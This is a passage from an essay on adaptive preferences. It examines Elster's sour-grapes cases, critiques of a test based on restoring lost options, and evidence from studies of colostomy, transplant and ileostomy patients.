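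### Hidden causes and autonomy

Suppose that someone does fail one of the versions. It is a further question whether others should give her preference less weight. Elster's reasons for not deferring to the fox come down to three claims:

1. A drive that the fox neither chose nor noticed lowered his opinion of the grapes.
2. A preference that arises in this way is not autonomous.
3. Satisfying a preference that is not autonomous does not justify the arrangement that produced it.

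The claim about autonomy is the weakest. Nussbaum, like Colburn, thinks it condemns too many innocent desires. Begon points out that most adults have dropped their childhood ambitions, often without knowing why, and nobody doubts their commitment to their present work for that reason. Baber goes further and values autonomy only as a means of getting what one prefers. She suggests that self-deception may be a better strategy than deliberate character planning, since it takes less effort. Yet she agrees with Elster that the fox's contentment does not justify keeping the grapes from him. Elster thinks so because the contentment has the wrong sort of cause, and Baber because the fox still prefers the grapes.

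Colburn tries to repair the claim about autonomy by limiting it to causes that have to stay hidden, since a person moved by such a cause has not decided for herself. The narrower claim no longer covers hunger or most career changes, but it is not easy to apply. Begon imagines a disabled person who learns in therapy that her preference comes from stigma, pushes the thought to the back of her mind and insists she never wanted to go to university anyway. Begon says the cause is still hidden from her in the relevant sense, because she has not taken it in. That seems right, but it means an observer must judge whether the reason someone gives is her real one.

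Colburn's argument also does little to challenge a consistent outlook. A woman who has absorbed a complete set of patriarchal norms may accept her lack of political rights because she thinks women belong at home. If told that her upbringing taught her this, she may agree and be grateful. She would then pass the disowning version of the test, so Colburn gives no reason to discount her preference.

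Elizabeth Barnes, who writes on disability, proposes looking for a clear conflict between a preference and the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. An observer can do this without guessing about options the person never had. Begon replies that women who have absorbed the more everyday kinds of sexism may feel no such conflict, and that situations people are right to prefer can also cause them stress and fear.

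### The holder's own verdict

Bruckner puts the burden of proof on those who would discount a preference. He holds that a preference ordinarily gives its holder some reason to act on it, though other considerations can defeat that reason. Because past choices and circumstances shape nearly all preferences, a lack of options does not defeat that reason merely by shaping the preference. The holder can defeat it by rejecting the preference on reflection. Bruckner concludes that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing.

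Some philosophers deny the starting point, that a preference gives a person some reason to act on it. They hold that a sudden urge to drink cyanide gives no reason to drink it. But that case is extreme, and a weaker principle covering ordinary preferences would be enough for the fox and the Stoic. The step from "circumstances shape nearly all preferences" to "this influence is harmless" is more doubtful. All beliefs have causes too, but a belief that comes from wishful thinking deserves less trust than one that comes from looking. Bruckner needs to show that a lack of options shapes preferences more in the way that looking shapes beliefs than in the way that wishing does, and the answer may vary from case to case. Having no chance to play football led the chess player to find out what chess was like, but the fox found out nothing about the grapes.

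Bruckner acknowledges that endorsement has its own problem, since a person can reflect on inconsistent preferences and endorse them. Requiring her to reflect with full information about the alternatives could solve this, but hardly anyone could meet that standard. Under a lower standard, the woman with the consistent patriarchal outlook will endorse her preferences as firmly as the chess player endorses his.

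### Adaptation as evidence

Dale Dorsey doubts that any version of the test could explain why some preferences deserve less weight. He accepts that preferences can be problematic, but denies that being adaptive makes them so.

The cases of the chess player and Ehnmark support Dorsey. Both people formed an attachment in captivity that they would not have formed outside it, and both attachments outlasted it. Yet most people would trust his love of chess more readily than her affection for a man who had helped to hold her hostage. An opponent of Dorsey could reply that fear shaped her preference, while boredom shaped his. The way a preference formed would then matter after all, but only because of the fear, and the mere lack of options would still explain nothing.

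Begon's pair of cases supports the same conclusion. People may mistrust a woman's unconsidered preference to undergo genital cutting but not another woman's equally unconsidered preference to avoid it. They may also mistrust a carefully considered decision to undergo it if the woman needs to marry to have any economic security and cannot marry otherwise. The harm and the injustice of the circumstances distinguish the suspect preferences from the others, not the amount of reflection or the presence of adaptation.

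Even if Dorsey is right that adaptation does not in itself make a preference less important, it can still matter as evidence. Suppose that 100 villagers have no clinic. If one opened, 60 would use it and 40 would not, because they are content with a local healer. If nobody has adapted, a survey finds 40 people against the clinic, none of whom would use it. If half of the 60 have talked themselves out of wanting a clinic, the survey finds 70 people against it, and 30 of those, or about 43 per cent, would use it if it opened. A planner who knows this should trust each refusal less than she would if nobody had adapted.

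Some of the harm from this caution falls on the 40 villagers who meant what they said, because the planner doubts them too on the basis of what their neighbours have done. Begon warns that unjustified mistrust of people who already have little voice may be a serious injustice. The planner's doubt is a good reason to find out more about individual villagers, but not to overrule any of them.

### Preferences as guides to well-being and to justice

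Begon thinks there is no general answer to how far one should defer to preferences, because people consult them for different purposes. A preference can be a good guide to what benefits someone and a bad guide to what society owes her, or the reverse.

She imagines a disabled person who decides against higher education because the institutions that offer it are exclusive and unaccommodating. The decision is sensible, and the person fully understands it, so anyone asking what is good for her in the present circumstances should take her word for it. But her decision doesn't prove that the government has treated her fairly, since she would prefer an accessible university if there were one. That preference is a good guide to justice, unlike her actual choice.

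Someone else may have become so convinced that university is not for people like her that she would not want an accessible place either. If this view fits with the rest of her beliefs, Begon still treats her as the authority on her present interests, but doesn't let the view settle what opportunities the person should have had.

In other cases a preference is a poor guide to well-being but raises no issue of justice. A deaf person may prefer a life without music because of influences she would not endorse, so she may be mistaken about her own interests. But if other kinds of aesthetic experience are open to her, Begon sees no injustice for the state to correct. Khader complains that theories about autonomy assume that people with adaptive preferences reflect less than everyone else. Begon replies that almost everyone has some preferences with hidden causes, so having one is not a sign of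 a defective mind and does not by itself justify interference.

Begon's distinction depends on being able to say what society owes people without simply asking what they want, and a utilitarian such as Baber would not grant that this is possible. The disagreement makes no practical difference if a person would like an accessible university, because Baber would also want it to open. The case is harder if she does not want a place. To justify opening the university for her sake, Baber would have to claim that she would choose it with full information, and that might be false. Begon does not need that claim, but she does need a theory of justice that establishes what the person should have had, whatever the person herself thinks.

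### Before and after

Terlazzo adds that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another. Her argument rests on transformative experiences, which change a person so deeply that she comes to care about different things. After such an experience, what she adaptively prefers may be better for her, as she now is, than the alternative. Judged from before the experience, though, a different transformation that did not leave her with this preference might have been better for her. Terlazzo holds that this is true on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

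The part about the later self is easy to accept when the person has built a life around what she came to want. Begon's woman who gave up science may be such a case. For Begon, if the woman has spent years in philosophy and now sees more value in it than in science, her preference is no longer adaptive. If she can find no independent reason for the preference, Begon thinks she would be better off giving it up. Terlazzo's argument gives some reason to doubt this. The woman's skills and friendships may all be in philosophy by now, and she might lose more by leaving than she could gain by returning to science, even if she could not justify her original choice.

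The claim about the earlier self is harder to test because it compares two lives she has not lived and two sets of values she does not yet have. Mongin's objection to Elster, that people cannot rank what lies outside their experience, applies here too, so her earlier preferences may be a poor guide to both lives. If something else decides which life is better, such as how much health or friendship each would contain, those preferences matter less than the argument suggests.

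The difference between the two points in time is easier to see with the chess player, whose case doesn't require a deep transformation. Before his sentence, a prison with a football pitch would have suited him better, so the governor cannot defend the lack of one by citing how much former inmates love chess. But a friend buying him a birthday present now should still get him a chess set.

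## Cases the test sorts wrongly

The option-restoration test is right to count the released chess player's preference as learned, since he has played both games. But the test works only if opening an option changes what a person can do and nothing else that affects her preference. Otherwise, it can class a learned preference as adaptive (a false positive) or an adaptive preference as learned (a false negative). Each invented person below has an option that is open at the first of three dates, closed at the second, and open again at the third.

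### Adapted people who stay away

A woman plays the piano every evening and prefers it to the radio. She then moves to a flat where the lease forbids instruments, and within a year she regards amateur playing as noisy vanity, although she has learned nothing new about it. Fifteen years later she inherits a house with a good piano. Her fingers are stiff, she plays badly, and after a few evenings she goes back to the radio. Her preference has survived, so the test classes it as learned. But it looks like entrenchment, the persistence of an adaptive preference after the missing option returns.

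But she may have dropped her old contempt as soon as she saw the keys, and now avoid the piano only because she dislikes her own wrong notes. Suppose she values a year of playing well at 10, a year of radio at 6 and a year of playing badly at 3, and needs two years of practice to play well again. If she expects to have ten more years, practising gives her 2 × 3 + 8 × 10 = 86 and the radio gives her 60, so she practises. If she expects to have only three, practising gives her 16 and the radio 18, so she stays with the radio. Two people who adapted in the same way and shed their contempt equally fast could therefore get opposite verdicts because one is older.

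Other obstacles lie outside the person. A woman likes eating lunch in the café on the square until the town council bars women from it, and she comes to think of cafés as places for idlers. Ten years later the council lifts the ban, but her neighbours still gossip about any woman who sits there, so she eats at home, and the test classes this preference as learned. But the council has restored only legal permission, not the lunch without gossip that she lost. Even if the gossip stops, she may be too frightened to go in because she remembers the police dragging a friend out of the café.

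If she has sunk into the resignation Breakey describes, she may still want lunch at the café but not go, because she has come to think her wants give no one a reason to act. The distaste Breakey finds in Elster's examples is much shallower and easier to shed. The test therefore probably works best on people who have adapted shallowly and worst on those most affected by deprivation.

A preference can also outlast the pressure that produced it without being a mistake. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practice tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As a free adult, she still loves the exercise, the competition and her own excellence. The test classes her love of tennis as learned, which is right about tennis, since she knows the game thoroughly. But the practice may have left her no time to find out whether she would have liked painting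 more. Breakey uses the example to argue that a ban on tennis would do Amy real harm, wherever her love of it came from.

### Tastes that people never discover

The model in *Preference Discovery* helps explain why Amy might never take up painting. In it, an agent called Alice faces a random basket of fruit at each date. Her true tastes never change, but she starts with only a guess about each fruit and can correct it only by eating at least a minimum amount, a "nibble". The nibble costs money that she could have spent on something she already likes. She therefore tries an unpromising fruit only if the enjoyment she expects to lose today is smaller than the expected benefit of choosing better later, discounted for the wait. Some fruits never meet this condition, so she never corrects her first guess about them.

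Adaptation can keep a person from meeting the condition. A man who has never swum moves to a town with public baths and thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of enjoying swimming. A swim he enjoys would be worth 10 to him, a swim he dislikes −2, and staying at home 0. The expected value of a first swim is therefore 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, so he plans to go. Before he does, the baths close for repairs, and he persuades himself that his chance of enjoying it is only 10 per cent.

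When the baths reopen, a first swim is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. He would also learn from it whether to come back, which adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 for each later visit he could make. If he is patient, expecting one later visit is enough to make him try. If he has persuaded himself that the chance of liking it is only 5 per cent, a first swim is worth −1.4 and each later visit adds only 0.5, so he needs to expect at least three. The more he has convinced himself that he wouldn't like swimming, the less likely he is to try it and find out if he is wrong. If he stays away, the test classes his preference for staying at home as learned, although he has learned nothing. The version of the test that requires a trial would avoid this mistake.

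In the model, this kind of failure is more likely for people who are impatient, risk-averse, poor or short-lived, and for goods that are rare, expensive or available only in large amounts. The economists point out that these personal traits are all associated with disadvantaged groups. If they are right, false negatives will be most common among the people whose small expectations worried Sen.

Alice's preferences eventually settle, but not necessarily on her true tastes. Someone whose preference stays the same for years after an option returns may therefore still not know what the option is like. The economists also expect Alice's remaining errors to be mostly pessimistic, because she eventually tries the fruit she overrates and learns her mistake, but never tries much of the fruit she underrates. They tested the theory in an online experiment in which people spent a budget on goods whose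 value to them they could at first only guess. As predicted, participants kept their pessimistic errors, but they made more mistakes overall than the theory implies.

The model does not describe adaptation, because it treats true tastes as fixed and takes the first guesses as given. In the model, sour grapes can only explain why a guess is too low. If the closure of the baths had changed the man's true taste, so that he now disliked swimming, a trial would only confirm his low opinion.

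### Learned preferences that fade

A man eats alone in front of the television every evening. A storm cuts the power for a whole winter, and the households on his staircase cook together on the only gas stove. He finds that he likes his neighbours and being useful to them, and he says truthfully that he prefers these meals to his old evenings. The power returns in spring, and by summer he is eating alone again. The test therefore classes his preference for shared meals as adaptive, although he learned something about such meals that he might never have discovered otherwise.

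His neighbours may have stopped coming once their own cookers worked. In that case the return of the power took away the shared meals just as the storm had taken away the television, and he may want company as much as ever. Or the meals may have continued while he lost his taste for them. Part of what he valued was that people relied on one another, which is hard to keep valuing when they no longer need to.

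Temptation can produce the same verdict. Another man spends his Saturdays in a betting shop and loses more than he can afford. The shop closes, he starts going for walks with his daughter, and he comes to value the walks for good reasons. Then a new shop opens, and within a month he is spending his Saturdays betting again. A test based on how he spends his Saturdays would class his preference for the walks as adaptive. But he may still think the walks are better, and on Baber's definition, which is based on considered choices, he could prefer them even while placing a bet.

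In other cases the preference does change, and for a good reason. A woman buys her cheese at a market on an island until the ferry stops running. She then tries the stalls in her own town, finds one whose cheese she thinks is better, and comes to prefer shopping there. When the ferry starts again, she crosses out of curiosity, discovers that a new dairy on the island makes even better cheese, and returns every week. The test classes her preference for the local stall as adaptive, but she learned something at each market. Restoring an option usually lets people find out what it is like, so a preference may vanish because of what they learn.

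In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli separate changes that come from learning about the world from fundamental changes, in which what a person wants changes without any new information about something she already wanted. The cheese-buyer's change is of the first kind, since she wanted good cheese all along. The test cannot tell the two kinds apart because it shows only that a preference has vanished. Strohmaier and Messerli believe that fundamental change happens, but they mention the opposing view that only people's information ever changes.

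*Preference Discovery* also predicts such reversals. Alice may choose one bundle from a basket and later choose another from an identical basket because she has tasted something new in between. The probability that she does so falls towards zero over time.

### The conditional fallacy

The test defines an adaptive preference as one that would vanish if the option were open. Conditional definitions like this go wrong when making the condition true would alter the thing they define. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this mistake and found it in work on knowledge and moral obligation and in John Rawls's definition of "good". A blog post, *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006), gives a simple example. An ideal version of a person would believe "I am ideal", but it doesn't follow that the actual person ought to believe it. Hyun, in *Internalism, Ideal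 Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, quotes Robert Johnson's diagnosis that people overlook ways in which the thing they are analysing depends on the conditional they use to analyse it.

The man on the staircase valued shared meals partly because the power was off, so restoring the power removed part of the basis for his preference. Resuming the ferry likewise gave the cheese-buyer the information that changed her mind. For the pianist and the woman who avoids the café, however, opening the option changed too little, because the stiff fingers and the gossip remained.

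Some false negatives can be removed by adding the missing conditions to the test and asking what the woman would do if the café were open and she were not afraid. But each added condition also makes the person in the hypothetical less like the real one. A case that Southwood's *Contractualism for Us As We Are* takes from Susan Wolf shows the risk. Someone attacked on a dark street would have screamed if she had chosen to, but is too frightened even to consider it. According to an old analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if she would succeed if she chose to. This implies that the victim is able to scream, because supposing that she chose to scream removes the terror that stops her. In the same way, an observer who asks what the café-goer would do without her fear may be asking about a bolder woman.

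Philosophers have met this problem in the theory that a person ought to do whatever she would want if she were fully informed and rational. Southwood discusses a squash player who cannot shake hands with a victorious opponent without punching her in the face. The player's ideal self might well want to shake hands, but the player clearly ought not to. Michael Smith's solution is to ask what the ideal self would advise the actual self to do. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* traces a similar idea to Peter Railton and adds David Sobel's warning that idealising a person can remove or alter reasons she has only because she is not ideal.

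One could apply the advice model to the pianist by imagining a version of her who had kept her piano and asking what she would advise the actual pianist to do. Since the actual pianist has stiff fingers and three years left, her adviser might well recommend the radio. This helps the pianist decide what to do now, but it doesn't settle whether her preference for the radio came from contempt or from knowledge. Southwood also notes that the advice model seems open to another mistake, which he calls the concessional fallacy. An adviser who takes the café-goer's fear as given may tell her to stay at home, which is what the gossips wanted.

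### The option that comes back

A restored option is seldom exactly the same as the one that was lost, and the difference can mislead the test. Suppose a man goes to the cinema with his sister every Friday until it closes. He takes up reading on Fridays and comes to think films trivial. When the cinema reopens, his sister has moved away and the tickets cost a little more, and he stays at home with a book. His choice does not show whether he adapted to the loss or discovered that he loves reading, because the option he lost, a Friday film with his sister, has not been restored. An improved option can mislead in the opposite direction. If the cinema had reopened with free tickets, he might have gone even if he had truly come to prefer books.

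The higher price alone could keep him away. *Adaptation of Tastes to Constraints* (Welsch 2004) models people who change the weight they put on their goals as the goals become easier or harder to attain. If two goals are close enough substitutes, a person puts no weight on the one that is harder to attain. Suppose reading and films are close enough substitutes for this man, and a film is still slightly harder to get than a book after the cinema reopens. Adaptation alone would then keep him indifferent to films, and the test would wrongly class his indifference as learned.

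In Welsch's model, whether people play down a goal they cannot easily reach or overcompensate depends on how easily other goals can replace it. A mildly interested reader who longs for a novel once the authorities ban it seems to be overcompensating. If the ban ends and she gives up after forty pages, the test classes her longing as adaptive. This is correct if the ban made her want the book, but she may also have learned from reading it that it is dull. Even if the verdict is correct, she came to want the lost option more, unlike the fox, who came to want it less, so a planner who took every adaptive preference as a sign of a suppressed want would misread her.

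### Repairing the test

Watching for longer corrects some errors. The gambler may tire of the betting shop, and the café-goer may go in once the gossip dies down. But it won't help with the man who avoids the baths, because in the discovery model people revise their guess about a thing only by trying it. He could be just as wrong after twenty years. During a long wait, the pianist also gets older, and people have time to form habits and adapt to the restored option.

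If the option is closed and reopened several times, repeated switching is better evidence of adaptation than a single switch. The fox will change his mind every time. Someone who has learned should change her mind once or twice and then stop, because in the model Alice never forgets a taste and her reversals die out. But the man on the staircase might also switch repeatedly, going back to the shared table in every power cut and to the television after it, although what he learned in the first winter was true.

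Restoring skill and social safety along with the option corrects false negatives like the pianist's and the café-goer's. If someone finds the pianist a good teacher, or the neighbours stop gossiping, their choices are better evidence of what they want. But no one can give the pianist back fifteen years, and after six months of lessons she might love the piano for reasons she never had before. An observer could not easily tell this new preference from a revived one. Restoring skill and safety also does not correct the test's errors about the gambler and the cheese-buyer, who lacked neither.

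Asking people for their reasons can separate those who behave alike. One person who stays away from a piano complains of stiff fingers, and another says that amateurs shouldn't play. The gambler might admit that he wishes he were out walking. But the fox can also give a reason, that the grapes are sour. Someone who has spent years listing the faults of what she cannot have may even offer more reasons than someone who has learned. It is better to ask how people found out what they claim to know. The woman who turned to berries after the blight can describe how they tasted, while the man who avoids the baths has discovered nothing about them since they closed. Even this question fails if the cause of the preference is hidden from the person, as Colburn thinks it is in adaptive preferences, or if she is afraid to tell a stranger what her neighbours would do.

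The two-directional test gives each group the other's circumstances. People who have only berries gain access to grapes, and people who have both lose the grapes. The test has four simple outcomes.

| People who gain grapes | People who lose grapes | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Come to prefer grapes | Still prefer grapes | Grapes suit most people better, and those without them had adapted or did not know |
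| Still prefer berries | Come to prefer berries | Berries suit most people better, and those with grapes had not found out |
| Come to prefer grapes | Come to prefer berries | Both groups adapt to what they have |
| Still prefer berries | Still prefer grapes | Both groups keep to what they are used to, or their tastes differ |

People who gain grapes will take them up both when grapes are better and when people simply like whatever they can get, so watching only this group can't separate the two explanations. Watching the other group as well does separate them. It also distinguishes a learned preference for berries from mere loyalty to the familiar, which the ordinary test confuses. The other group can also help with the man who avoids the baths, because if regular swimmers still long to swim after their own baths close, his low opinion of swimming is more likely to come from ignorance.

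The comparison works only if the two groups were alike to begin with, and because it describes groups, it cannot show which individuals adapted. Losing grapes and gaining them are not exact opposites, because people who lose grapes remember them, whereas people who gain them may never have tasted one before. It is also hard to justify taking grapes away from people for the sake of a comparison.

Running the test in both directions doesn't correct the false positive on the staircase either. If households with power went through a winter without it, they might come to prefer shared meals and then lose that preference when the power returned. Like the man on the staircase, they would seem to be adapting to whatever they had. We could not tell from their choices whether people see the worth of shared meals more clearly when they need one another or when they are comfortable.

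## Evidence from patients who recovered

The pianist and the cinema-goer are invented, but surgeons do restore some options that illness takes away. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the large bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag worn on the skin. An ileostomy does the same with the small bowel, and both are called ostomies. Some ostomies are permanent, but surgeons can reverse others and restore normal bowel function.

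Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post and 567 members of the public over the internet to find out what each group thought life with a colostomy was worth. Of the patients, 100 had already had the operation reversed.

### Trading years for health

The researchers used the time trade-off, which measures how much of their life people would give up to be in full health. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public policy* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes the version they gave to colostomy patients. The patient imagines she has ten years left and decides how many of the 120 months she would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. If eight healthy years seem as good to her as ten with a colostomy, she values life with a colostomy at 8/10, or 0.8, on a scale where full health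 is 1.

*Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation of colorectal cancer* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016) lists the values the three groups gave. The last column below gives them in months out of ten years.

| Group | People | Value of life with a colostomy | Months given up out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 95 | 0.84 | 19 |
| Former patients | 100 | 0.64 | 43 |
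| Members of the public | 567 | 0.63 | 44 |

Boyd and colleagues found a similar gap among people treated for rectal cancer. They used the standard gamble, which measures the risk of death a person would accept to be rid of a condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, patients with a colostomy valued life with one at 0.915, and patients who had received radiotherapy instead valued it at 0.804.

Health economists use such values to decide which treatments are worth paying for. A year with normal bowels is worth 0.16 more than a year with a colostomy according to current patients' values, and 0.36 or 0.37 more according to those of former patients and the public. Using the values of former patients or the public instead of current patients' therefore makes an operation that reverses colostomies look more than twice as valuable.

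All three groups would give up time to avoid a colostomy, so none of them resembles the fox. Current patients mind the colostomy less than other people do, but they still prefer normal function. Elster's condition covers every pair of options, though, and someone who comes to mind a colostomy more or less will reverse their ranking of some pairs. Suppose a current patient and a former patient, with the values in the table, each choose between ten years with a colostomy and seven years without one. The current patient values the ten years as much as 8.4 healthy ones, so she takes them. The former patient values them as much as 6.4, so he takes the seven. If a patient's valuation really falls from 0.84 to 0.64 after the reversal operation, she reverses a strict preference between those two lives.

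### Lost acceptance or lost memory

If the valuations do fall in this way, the current patients' acceptance of the colostomy is adaptive by the option-restoration test, because they accepted it while they had no alternative and stopped when they got one. Smith and colleagues favour another explanation. The former patients had lived with a colostomy, yet they valued it almost exactly as the public did. The researchers suggest that these patients misremembered their experience and relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected their lives. In that case their judgement is no better informed than anyone else's.

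Adaptation and poor memory both predict the match between 0.64 and 0.63, so the match doesn't distinguish between them. If patients had accepted the colostomy only because they had to, recovery would presumably return them to the opinion they held before they fell ill, which was probably the public's opinion.

How far the test can be trusted depends on which explanation is right. If former patients have forgotten what life with a colostomy was like, then current patients have learned that it is easier to live with than outsiders imagine, and people lose this knowledge when they recover. The test would still class current patients' acceptance as adaptive, which would be a false positive, as with the man who came to enjoy his neighbours' company during the power cut. The model in *Preference Discovery* does not allow for such a case because it assumes that people never forget a taste.

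Both groups have also lived both ways, since the current patients had working bowels before their surgery. They differ in how they live now, and their valuations may depend on that, just as Elster's labourer may prefer the city only while he lives there. The survey compared different people at one time, so the researchers did not see any individual's valuation fall.

### What patients remember after a transplant

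To check a patient's memory, researchers need a record from before the recovery. *Do retrospective and prospective quality of life assessments differ for pancreas-kidney transplant recipients?* (Adang, Kootstra and colleagues, 1998) reports such records for 22 people with type 1 diabetes and kidney failure. The patients rated their quality of life from 0 (worst imaginable) to 10 (best imaginable) before a combined pancreas and kidney transplant, and again 5, 12 and 18 months after. At each later interview, they also rated their life before the transplant in hindsight.

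Before the operation, the transplant patients rated their lives at 5.23 on average. Eighteen months afterwards, they rated their present lives at 7.40 and their old lives at 3.05. The improvement was 2.17 points measured against their original rating and 4.35 points, twice as much, measured against their hindsight rating. The patients were right that their lives had improved, but they now rated their old lives far lower than they had while living them. Their hindsight ratings hardly changed between the three interviews.

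Poor memory could explain this, but so could a response shift, a change in the standard by which someone judges her life. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* illustrates the difference with an imaginary prostate patient named Bill. Six months after an operation, Bill rates his current health at 5 out of 10 and his health before the operation at 9. He thinks he told the doctor 6 at the time, and explains that he didn't know then how bad the symptoms could get. The doctor had recorded a 3 and noted that Bill was very anxious, which Bill has since forgotten. The gap between 3 and 6 is a memory error, while the gap between 6 and 9 comes from the change in his standard.

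Adang and colleagues asked for only one figure about the past, so their data cannot separate response shift from faulty memory in this way. They favour response shift because the transplant patients' errors went consistently downwards, whereas a study of hip replacements by Mancuso and Charlson found errors in no consistent direction and attributed them to memory. This argument is not strong, because people who reason that they must have been miserable before an operation that helped them will also make errors in one direction. Smith and colleagues suspect this kind of memory error in former colostomy patients.

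*A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* (2021) describes two studies by Aleem and colleagues, one of neck surgery and one of lower back surgery. A year after the operation, these patients also recalled their earlier condition as worse than they had reported at the time. Another review, by Kwong and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about how far researchers can rely on recollection, so the size of the problem probably varies.

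The outcome of the treatment also seems to affect how patients judge their lives before it. Adang and colleagues cite a study by Kiebert and colleagues in which patients whose bodies had rejected both transplanted organs tended to raise their opinion of life before the transplant. If patients think worse of their old lives after a success and better of them after a failure, then a former patient's opinion of her illness depends partly on how she is now.

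Patients' high ratings of their lives while ill could be distorted if people who have been very ill use the scale more generously. Loewenstein and Ubel tested this by asking patients with diabetes or emphysema, and people without these illnesses, to rate 26 other circumstances as well, from dandruff and a long commute to quadriplegia. If the patients were using the whole scale more generously, they should have rated these higher too, but they did not. They also ranked their own illness as less severe, compared with the other circumstances, than people without it did, and a more generous use of the scale cannot change a ranking. However, *It must be awful for them* reports that people's own health does influence how they distinguish between milder and more severe conditions. So patients' opinion of their illness while they have it probably reflects more than how they use the scale, though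 their health still affects their judgement.

Poor memory weakens a former patient's claim to know better than she did while ill, but it doesn't show that the option-restoration test gave the wrong result. The test checks only whether the preference she had while ill has disappeared, and it can have disappeared even if she misremembers how bad the illness was. Her memory matters when someone else, such as a health authority, has to choose between listening to her and listening to a patient who is still ill.

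Patients' expectations can be wrong as well. Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and misremembering*, surveyed people with kidney failure and found that a transplant improved their quality of life, but by less than they had expected. The patients also misremembered their life before the transplant. They had overestimated the benefit of something they hoped to get, whereas people in the experiments by Sjåstad and his colleagues expected too little joy from a success they thought unlikely. The difference may depend on how likely people think it is that the option will become available.

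### Satisfaction while waiting for a reversal

Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, tested whether the prospect of getting an option back affects how people adjust to losing it. Of 96 eligible patients who had just received an ostomy at the University of Michigan Medical Center, 74 agreed to take part and returned the first questionnaire, a week after leaving hospital. The researchers excluded three who did not know whether their ostomy was reversible, leaving 41 patients with reversible ostomies and 30 with permanent ones.

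Patients answered again after one month and six months. They rated their agreement with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" on a scale from 1 to 7. They also placed their present life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

| Measure and group | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
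| Ladder (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Patients with permanent ostomies became more satisfied on both measures, and the difference between the two groups' trends was statistically significant. The decline among patients with reversible ostomies was small enough to be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that they did not adapt than that hope made them steadily unhappier. Symptoms do not explain the difference, since both groups had similar trouble with them and were bothered by them slightly more over time.

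The researchers could not assign ostomies at random. They argue that the type a person gets depends mostly on anatomy, so it should have little to do with their psychology. But cancer had caused 18 of the 30 permanent ostomies and only 7 of the 41 reversible ones, and 53 per cent of the permanent group were women, compared with 27 per cent of the reversible group. People who have survived cancer surgery may grow more cheerful over time, however they feel about the ostomy. The researchers adjusted for the cause of the ostomy and for its effect over time, but 71 people is a small sample for such adjustments.

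The researchers also lost many participants, with 59 of the 71 returning the second questionnaire and 45 the third. Eight died or became more ill, four from each group, and nine withdrew. Surgeons had also reversed some of the reversible ostomies, three before the second questionnaire and 13 before the third, and the researchers discarded these patients' satisfaction scores from then on. This left 33 people with usable scores at both one week and six months, 19 with permanent ostomies and 14 with reversible ones. The result was much the same among these 33, and those who dropped out had started with similar scores to those who stayed.

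Similar starting scores do not make the 14 a representative group, because they were still waiting six months after surgery, when many others had already had their reversals. Some may have had complications or expected to be back to normal by then. Their low satisfaction could come from disappointment at the delay as much as from hope. The researchers also removed everyone who recovered, so the study can't show how satisfied people were after the reversal.

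Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why hope might make it harder to adapt to a loss. Accepting a loss is painful, and people may put it off while they think they might not have to. They may not want to make an effort that would turn out to be unnecessary. An uncertain future also makes it harder to find something good in a misfortune, and the prospect of a better life constantly reminds people what is wrong with their present one. These reasons fit Colburn's view that adaptive preferences depend on what people believe they cannot have. They also suggest that announcing a restoration can change people before the option becomes available.

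The option-restoration test is hard to apply to patients. Those who can regain a lost option often expected to, so they may never have adapted to its absence. Most patients who did adapt have permanent losses, so nobody can run the test on them.

It also suggests another explanation of the 2006 survey. All the former patients in it must have had reversible colostomies. The current patients probably included a larger share with permanent ones, since people with a reversible colostomy leave that group once it is reversed. If patients who expect a reversal never come to accept the bag, the former patients may have valued life with it at about 0.64 all along. They would then have neither lost an adaptive preference nor forgotten anything. The researchers could have checked this by giving the time trade-off separately to patients still waiting for a reversal.

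Later research fits the idea that people adapt, but provides less evidence about hope. *Time after ostomy surgery and type of treatment* (2020) followed colorectal cancer patients with temporary or permanent colostomies. Quality of life had improved in various respects after three to five months, and the improvement lasted to between six and eight months, although some patients got worse. These results show adjustment in the mixed group, but not whether it came from patients with temporary colostomies, permanent ones, or both.

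### Patients with an internal reservoir

Some patients have been asked to compare living with an ileostomy and living without one. People with severe ulcerative colitis, a disease that inflames the bowel, may need their large bowel removed. They can then live with a permanent ileostomy, or surgeons can build an internal reservoir from the small bowel so that they can use the toilet again. Many who choose the reservoir live with a temporary ileostomy between the stages of surgery.

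Røkke, Iversen and colleagues (2011), in *Long-Term Followup of Patients with Active J-Reservoirs after Restorative Proctocolectomy for Ulcerative Colitis*, surveyed patients in Norway who had J-reservoirs, an average of 6.8 years after the operation. Of those who answered the question, 86.4 per cent said life with the reservoir was better than life with the ileostomy, and most of these said it was much better. Another 9.4 per cent said it was worse. One patient often wanted the ileostomy back, and seven sometimes considered it.

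Most patients preferred the reservoir to the bag, even though it fell far short of the normal health they had lost. They typically went to the toilet six times a day and once at night. About 19 per cent were incontinent often or sometimes, three quarters had to restrict their food, and 93 per cent reported some restriction on work, social life, exercise, sex or diet. Thirteen patients regretted the operation often or sometimes.

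The researchers left out 14 of the original 125 patients because surgeons had removed the reservoir or taken it out of use. Those patients had the worst experience with the reservoir, so leaving them out biases the result in its favour. Of the 96 people who answered the question, 83 preferred the reservoir. Even if all 14 excluded patients had preferred the ileostomy, the share would be 83 out of 110, or about 75 per cent.

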